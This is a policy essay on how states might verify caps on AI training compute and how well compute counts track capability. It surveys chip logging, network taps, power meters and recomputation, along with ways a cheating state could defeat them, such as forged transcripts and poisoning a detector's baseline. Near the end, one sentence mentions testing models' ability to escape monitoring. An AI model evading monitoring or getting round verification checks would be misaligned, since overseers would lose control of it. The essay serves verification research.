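A complete register of chips would show each government how much computation the other could do, but not what the other was using it for. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or test a new method. The register would be enough if two states only capped how many chips each could own, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A cap on FLOP per second, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) mentions as an alternative to a cap on total FLOP, could be checked in much the same way, because inspectors can look up a chip's top speed. But such caps also restrict computing for medical research and customer service. A limit on training runs would avoid this, though to check it inspectors would have to find out how much the chips had computed and for what purpose.

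Baker's earlier study of nuclear treaties found that chips are easier to track than algorithms or data, and Baker and colleagues agree. But that comparison doesn't show how accurate an account of the chips would be.

### An account for one large site

Suppose a developer declares a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they average 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform

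100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The jobs on the developer's list add up to 95% of this. The missing 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and equals four and a half days of work by the whole site. But there may be no secret run, because the gap disappears if the chips averaged 38% of their top speed. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to know the average to within about 1.3 percentage points. That would be hard, since Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software.

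The larger the owner, the smaller the error that inspectors can afford:

| Chips | Computation in 90 days (FLOP) | Share that equals 10²⁵ | Share that equals 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2% | 32% |
| **1.7 million** (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| **20 million** (world, end of 2025) | 6.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.016% | 0.16% |

A cheat could also make the run harder to detect by spreading it over several quarters. At the site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 32% of one quarter's computation, but only 8% of each quarter's if it lasted a year. Inspectors might therefore detect a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at one site by simple subtraction, but they would have little chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that way at a company with more than a million chips. To detect the smaller run, they need a way to trace individual runs.

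### Shavit's scheme for tracing training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes such a scheme. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The chips would keep evidence of what they had trained, the owner would have to explain that evidence, and inspectors would check that no chips were missing.

Each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy whatever part of a model's parameters was in its memory. Doing this once every ten days on average would be enough. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would store only its hash, a short code calculated from the data. In practice nobody can find different data with the same hash, so the owner couldn't later substitute another copy. The timing has to be random because otherwise the owner could load a harmless model just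 before each interruption.

The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the training data in the order used, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the parameters saved at intervals. Inspectors would at first receive only hashes of the transcript. They would then pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and a small cluster that both sides trust would retrain the model from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint, though small random differences in how the hardware calculates would prevent an exact match. If it was close, and the transcript also led to the fragment that the chip had logged, the inspectors would know which run the chip had taken part in and could calculate the run's FLOP. The trusted cluster would have no outside connection, so the developer's data and parameters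 would stay inside it.

Finally, inspectors would examine chips chosen at random from a register. They would check serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Owners who didn't want foreigners in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site, since most chips sit in servers that technicians can easily remove.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips because a large run occupies so many of them. Shavit calculates that they would need to examine 60 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s, or about 6,000 from an owner with ten million, to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the numbers rise to about 770 and 77,000. Shavit also estimates that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could catch runs of that size anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each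 three times as fast as an H100. Those chips would equal 30 million H100s, a level the world's stock probably passed during 2026.

The scheme would detect secret use of the missing 5% much more reliably than subtraction does. Suppose all 100,000 chips spent four and a half days on a secret run. If each chip logged a snapshot every ten days on average, about 36% of them would have logged at least one fragment of the secret model. Inspectors who examined only ten chips would have a 99% chance of finding a fragment that the owner couldn't explain, and they wouldn't need to know the utilisation.

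This depends on the logs and transcripts being genuine, which is the scheme's main weakness. A state that possesses a chip can eventually defeat its firmware, so inspectors would rely on signs of physical damage. It could also forge transcripts. Shavit's method builds on an earlier technique called proof of learning, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. A state might present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to begin with random parameters that anyone could regenerate from a short seed. But a state might be willing to spend twice what the original training cost on a convincing forgery, and Shavit leaves open whether anyone can devise an efficient check that is secure against that.

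One of the proposed defences is also weaker now than it was in 2023. The owner would hash the training data before the run began, when it couldn't yet know which fragments the chips would log. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts, much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

### Network taps and recomputation

Later designs mostly avoid relying on AI chips to report on themselves, partly because replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. One alternative is a network tap, a separate device that copies the data passing through a cable. Links between individual chips would be very difficult to tap because they carry terabytes a second through proprietary equipment. Links between servers carry less, around 100 gigabytes a second, but that would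 still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so inspectors would have to work from samples.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how they might do it. The tap sends the inspectors only hashes, and the developer keeps the traffic itself. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the developer must bring the matching traffic to a sealed room in its own data centre. There, three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the recorded work and check that it gives the recorded output. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree, and the developer can see exactly what leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar precaution for the tap, in which several processors, none of them trusted by both sides, check the same hashes.

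Repeating a sample of the work is called recomputation. Suppose a developer has declared thousands of jobs of similar size, and 1% of the declarations are false. If inspectors recompute 500 jobs, the chance that they pick at least one with a false declaration is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. At the site with 100,000 chips, 1% of the computation is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a sample of this size would be precise enough even for the EU's threshold. But recomputation only tests jobs on the list, so to find a job the developer left off, inspectors have to notice traffic that the list doesn't explain.

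It helps if recomputation gives exactly the same answer, because a developer could use any permitted difference to hide something. AI chips often add numbers in varying order, which affects the rounding. The draft reports an exact replay of a language model with 4 billion parameters. For this to work, the developer has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided up the model, and how many requests they processed together. Other designs accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one for customers who want to check that a company trained or ran the model they paid for.

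A zero-knowledge proof, like the one physicists proposed for warheads, would remove the need for a sealed room, but so far such proofs are very slow for AI computation. The draft cites one that took an A100 chip 803 seconds to cover one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. By the usual formula, that pass takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which the same chip would normally finish in under half a second.

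Taps suit inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so inspectors could tap every connection into and out of that group and see mostly requests and answers. In a large training run, many thousands of chips exchange updates constantly, so inspectors would have to tap every connection into and out of the whole cluster or sample the enormous traffic between chips inside it. Baker and colleagues say that confirming from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

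### Meters, people and six layers

Inspectors could also attach meters to the chips' power supply and compare the readings with the declared jobs. In the simplest version, they count the hours for which chips were active and compare the total with the hours the declared jobs should have taken. The site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its declared jobs come to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the inspectors assume 40% utilisation, those jobs account for every hour. But if the developer has secretly reached 45%, the same jobs take only 192 million hours, and the other 24 million are enough for a hidden run of nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspectors assume 45% to allow for this, an honest developer that only manages 40% will be unable to explain 11% of its chip-hours. A secret improvement in methods can therefore make estimates of physical computation wrong, as well as change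 what the computation achieves.

Power readings alone can't show precisely how much computation a chip performs, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the owner controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. With the meter alone, the upper limit was 116% of what the chips could do at top speed in the declared format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. The paper also gives a schedule that could hide at least 41%. In the best case, where inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

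For 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 5.9% of top speed over 90 days is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 15% of what they actually computed. These limits are conservative, and newer chips may differ, but a good meter with a lot of extra help would apparently be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at a site of this size, but not a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Because every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and meters combined with recomputation. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could expose a violation on its own. The technical layers are less independent than this suggests, because taps and meters both need a cluster that each side trusts to rerun jobs. If one side had corrupted that cluster,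 both layers would fail.

The layers that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's first paper on Gemini named 1,254, and any of them might have reported a serious violation. But a government could use a small team of loyal engineers, and as AI systems do more of the engineering, there will be fewer people who could report a violation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-site inspection is also possible today, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

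In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers from China and the West, try to describe the options in a way that both governments could use. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The labels seem to correspond roughly to people who inspect, evidence that a computation took place as declared, and equipment installed where the computation happens. They regard the three approaches as complementary, and add that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding ones both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

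### What existing laws count

Several laws already set thresholds in FLOP, but they demand much less precision than a treaty between rivals would. A 2023 American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to the cumulative compute used to train a model. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, this total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces). A developer may calculate the total from its chips and their running time or from the model's design, as long as it believes the answer is accurate to within 30%.

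The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in further training without becoming the modified model's provider, although that is nearly enough compute to bring a new model under the stricter rules.

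California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same number. The version that New York's legislature first passed also covered developers that trained smaller models to imitate a frontier model, even far below the threshold, if the computing for that training cost more than $5 million.

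These laws rely on developers to report on models they admit to training, and officials can punish a company that lies. An error of 30% is often harmless for that purpose, since a model declared at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still be above the EU's threshold if the true figure were 30% lower. Rival states would also have to rule out undeclared models. An error of 30% in accounting for the computation of 100,000 chips would leave room for a hidden training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

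### Work that is hard to classify

A treaty would also need rules for what computation to count, and reinforcement learning makes these hard to write. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts at programming tasks, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Producing the attempts takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the selected attempts takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the treaty counts both steps, but less than a quarter of that if it counts only the updates to the parameters.

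Producing the attempts is inference, which weakens proposals to separate training from inference physically. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data, so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. Such limits would obstruct updates to the parameters but do much less to stop the same chips from producing attempts, because each small group of chips can produce them alone and send them to a training cluster as ordinary text. A developer could even train on the answers it gave customers last month, so that computation it had honestly declared as inference would later contribute to training.

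Synthetic data raises the same problem across companies. If one company generates the data and another trains on it, the first company's computation has to count toward someone's total. Otherwise a government could have several firms prepare data for one very capable model while each firm stayed below the limit.

During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. If they repeat the whole forward pass, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. If an inspector correctly measured 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, an honest developer's formula would then give only 2.3 × 10²⁶, about 8 × 10²⁵ fewer. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on how much recalculation to allow.

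Developers could also hide work by claiming to have run the same job more often than they did, or by submitting code padded with calculations that their chips never carried out. Inspectors could look for duplicate jobs and ask for intermediate results that only a real run would produce. Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest of these tricks to counter.

Developers can already divide a training run between sites, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, that doing so will soon reduce efficiency very little. To detect divided runs under an international agreement, Shavit would sample from the world's whole stock of chips as if it had a single owner. Recomputation should also help, because if half of the updates came from another site, inspectors who reran a segment using only the first site's data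 wouldn't reproduce the next checkpoint.

### What engineers had tested by late 2026

In the most encouraging experiment so far, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a clamp-on probe to record the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours as it trained and ran a small language model. A detector learned the current patterns of the declared work, which was inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. Although it had no examples of training to learn from, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, some only five seconds long. The median detection delay was three seconds, and the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

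One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if the observed rate held at a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own detector, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters. Kimpson didn't test whether an operator could fool the detector by adjusting the hidden work.

The experiment also revealed an easy way to cheat. The detector learns from recordings made on the operator's own chips, and the operator can secretly train a model while the inspectors are recording. In one test, mixing 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of recordings was enough to stop the detector from flagging training that ran alongside inference. It raised no false alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no reason to suspect a fault. They could make the recordings on their own chips, but a detector trained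 on those recordings would then have to work on the operator's chips.

Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, trained their detectors on examples of both training and inference. They identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy under ordinary conditions. Detection fell to between 43% and 88% against some disguises that were new to the detectors, but one of the studies restored it to at least 98% by looking for the moment when the chip updates the parameters. All three experiments tried to recognise training without measuring how many FLOP it used, so their methods would be more useful for enforcing a ban on training at a particular site than a limit on the size of training runs.

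Larger trials had begun but had no published results yet. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which appeared after AI employees called for pacing tools in July 2026, describes two of them. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that also hosted Kimpson's chip, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team there controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and will publish failures as well as successes. The team's independence is valuable because both companies would benefit from demand for verification.

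A complete system has been proposed but not built. Shavit's random logging would need firmware that inspectors could trust, and nobody appears to have tried it on a frontier training run. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but a treaty would require taps that neither a developer nor a foreign intelligence agency could subvert. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their proposal would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides had verified. The pilots Amodo describes involve a few racks, but a treaty would have to cover sites with 100,000 chips or more.

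## How far a compute count tracks AI capability

Inspectors can learn less about a rival's AI capability from an accurate count of its FLOP when methods improve quickly or differ widely between rivals.

### How researchers measure progress in methods

The usual baseline comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The tests measured loss, which is low when a model has given a high probability to the word that actually came next. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers use more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D):

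loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues added a term that makes each parameter and token more effective every year. Suppose a year of progress makes one parameter as effective as 1.6 older ones, and one token as effective as 1.75. A developer can then reach the same loss with fewer of both, and since training compute is proportional to N × D, the run needs 1.6 × 1.75 = 2.8 times less compute.

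"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% range for the halving time was five to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over the whole period studied, increases in compute contributed more to model improvement than better methods did.

Several newer estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold from a group led by Hans Gundlach. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold. These figures don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Gundlach's group started from the falling price of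 running open models, whereas Ho and colleagues studied the compute needed to train models.

A lower figure comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The results also suggest that a rival who copied a good dataset would get most of the benefit without learning anything about the code.

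Small experiments may understate progress because some methods help only in large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho's group had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from small modern models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the run. By extrapolating to large runs, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

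*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the model for each token might be 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. This slightly favours a compute cap, which would hold developers at scales where some new methods help less. But the caps under discussion are around 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, far above the scale of the small experiments. Scale dependence also means that a steady threefold gain a year is partly an artefact of averaging. If one design change produced most of a decade's progress, the next decade could bring no such change or two of them.

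### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements that companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that competitors can see from the data where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

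overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. It also reports that a later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are measured in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the later model 47%. Small changes in loss can evidently accompany large changes in capability.

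Two days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

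Under the scaling formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Steady growth in compute should therefore produce a curve that flattens, but OpenAI's got steeper. OpenAI's effective compute must therefore have grown much faster in 2026, but an analyst can't tell from the loss data how much of this came from more chips and how much from better methods or data. A run with four times the compute would give the same loss as a run with methods four times as efficient, so the analyst would also need the number of FLOP used for each point. A sevenfold change in the slope also doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times as fast.

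Another, fairly mundane explanation is that the steep part of the curve may just show OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research to chips it had already accumulated. In that case, the curve should flatten again. The timing fits, since the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition. A few more models should be enough to show whether this explanation is right.

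Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises doubts about the measurements themselves. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the scores, and the company admits that the test set is small. More important for compute limits, the post notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, though it came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

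In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply, but two broad indices of capability showed no matching break in trend. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer, which could hide the break in the indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR calls this a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

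### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and distillation

Much of the progress that loss doesn't register comes from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered OpenAI with data on Claude. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and Radar Digital give examples from Anthropic's internal capability index:

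| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet** | Nearly the same | 130, 133, 140 |
| **GPT-4o and o3** | Roughly the same | 127, 149 |
| **GPT-4.5 and o3** | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137, 149 |

Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so differences of a few points may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much larger.

A treaty could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but that compute can add far more capability than the same amount used for pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually complete figures. Its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours to train. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took another 147,000 (5%) and raised its score on a hard American mathematics exam from 39% to 80%. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly describes reasoning training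 as giving comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

Reinforcement learning may not keep producing gains for so little compute. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that this makes reinforcement learning very wasteful of compute as developers scale it up. If so, further gains will need runs large enough for inspectors to notice, provided the treaty counts the compute used to generate attempts as well as the compute used to update the model.

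A model's capability also depends on how much compute it uses to answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ and often does much better, though its training compute is the same. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that developers could sometimes make up for a training run one-tenth the size by using ten to 100 times as much compute on each answer. A state that kept to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run might therefore match a model trained with 10²⁶ on some tasks. It would be unlikely to have enough compute to do this for millions of customers, but it could for a few military or research problems. Unlike a limit on the size of training runs, a limit on the number of chips would restrict such use.

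The effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are hard to separate, because developers adopted them within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around then on three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not trained models for such restrictive conditions.

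Distillation is the hardest of the three to account for. A developer has a strong model produce answers, then trains a weaker one to imitate them. DeepSeek did this with R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, the smaller model scored 73% on the same mathematics exam. A model of that size scored 47% when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly.

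The imitator may not need the permission of the stronger model's owner. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, training a model the size of V3 on all of them would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's original training compute. Inspectors who measured this accurately would record a very small training run. They could add the stronger model's training compute to the total, but it would be odd to count a rival's computation as the country's own.

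### Chinese models and American chips

Chinese models offer a rough test of how much a lead in chips matters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on most tests with about a sixth of the compute. This roughly matches the estimated threefold gain in efficiency a year, which would compound to nearly sevenfold over 21 months.

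The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, according to the customs-based estimate described earlier. But Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025. At a threefold gain a year, methods improve about 1.9-fold in seven months, much less than the sevenfold difference in computing power.

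A chip count would have ranked the United States and China correctly but exaggerated the gap between them, partly because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Chinese developers also benefit from published American research and probably from distillation, so their position is weaker evidence of how well they would do without a leader to follow. But that distinction wouldn't much reassure a government relying on a lead in chips. If rivals' methods are typically within a year of each other, a tenfold lead in compute is good evidence of who is ahead, but a twofold lead is almost no evidence at all.

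### How a fixed cap erodes

When the American executive order of 2023 adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, no known model had reached it. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than that. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his view that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better methods. Because the rules relied on that threshold, they also had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

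The disclosure complicates any treaty planned around 10²⁶ FLOP, since 8,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of that size in a year. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Anthropic's largest model took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that reproducing it with newer methods would still take 10²⁶. Even if that guess is right, the margin is only one more year of progress at the usual rate.

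If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run that needed 8,000 chips needs about 900 after two years. The next table shows how many H100s would be needed to match today's 10²⁶-FLOP model with a year of training, at different rates of efficiency growth. Its first and last rows use the ends of Ho and colleagues' range.

| Efficiency gain per year | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
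|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.8-fold** | 8,000 | 4,400 | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| **3-fold** | 8,000 | 2,700 | 900 | 300 |
| **5.3-fold** | 8,000 | 1,500 | 280 | 50 |

A cluster of 900 H100s draws about one megawatt, compared with ten for the original 8,000. Random checks of a register would also become less effective. The sample of 300 entries from a register of a million would have only a 24% chance of exposing 900 missing chips, down from 91% for 8,000. Inspectors would need nine times as many checks to restore the original odds, and would have to triple the number each year to maintain them.

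This assumes that the cheat has the best methods and that the treaty is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. A secret project would need chips for experiments to find those methods itself, unless it stole them. And if the treaty is only meant to slow the race, a fixed cap remains useful for much longer. Suppose that without a treaty, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow fourfold a year while efficiency tripled. Effective compute would then grow 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. With a cap on compute, it would grow only ninefold in two years. The treaty would have achieved a great deal, though developers would still eventually pass any particular danger point.

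### Lowering the cap when methods are secret

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended cutting the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold reduction that would offset about two years of threefold annual gains. That threshold determines which developers domestic rules cover, and a treaty would need a similar way to lower its own limit. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission amend its threshold in response to better algorithms.

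A treaty could set the reductions in advance, say by a factor of three each year. This would avoid annual negotiations, but the parties would have to guess how fast efficiency will rise. If it rose fivefold a year, after two years a developer at the cap could train a model that would have taken 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. If it rose only 1.8-fold a year, the cap would by then be equivalent to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would prohibit much work that the parties had meant to allow. The schedule also couldn't run for long, because after five years the limit would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which 33 H100s can perform in a year.

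The alternative is for the parties to review the evidence and adjust the cap, but developers hold most of the evidence. A company can measure its own progress by training models with old and new methods and comparing the compute they need. Davidson guesses that AI companies do this every few months. Outsiders can do the same only with published methods, so they get a lower limit on what the best developer can do. Their estimates of private runs can also be badly wrong. Nesov admitted in the LessWrong thread to having estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and after the disclosure thought that several of them had used less than a third of that.

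A developer with a secret fivefold gain has little reason to report it, because reporting it would justify a cut in the developer's own limit and show rivals that such a gain is possible. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data, and says that a lower reporting threshold could bring more of its own models under regulation than most other developers' models. This makes its recommendation of a lower threshold more credible. Under a binding cap, however, an efficient developer might favour a cut out of self-interest, because an equal cap removes any difference in compute and leaves methods to decide who leads. A state whose methods are five times as efficient keeps a five-to-one lead however low the cap goes, so a less efficient state would have good reason to question whether its rival supported the cut for safety or to make its lead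 permanent.

Pachocki's proposal would avoid some of this by changing what is measured. As Kaplan summarises it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. A limit on loss needs no adjustment for efficiency, because better methods lower the loss just as more compute does. But a developer could stay within the limit and shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or use the delay to improve its training methods. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models, including their ability to escape monitoring, with measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. These measures track what people fear more closely, but a foreign inspector would need far more access to check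 them than to count chips.

### A measure of capability or an early warning

The evidence on methods supports the R Street Institute's view that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage better than the institute's own argument about counting parameters did. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Hooker notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model from 2023. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Llama about 7 × 10²³, so a threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

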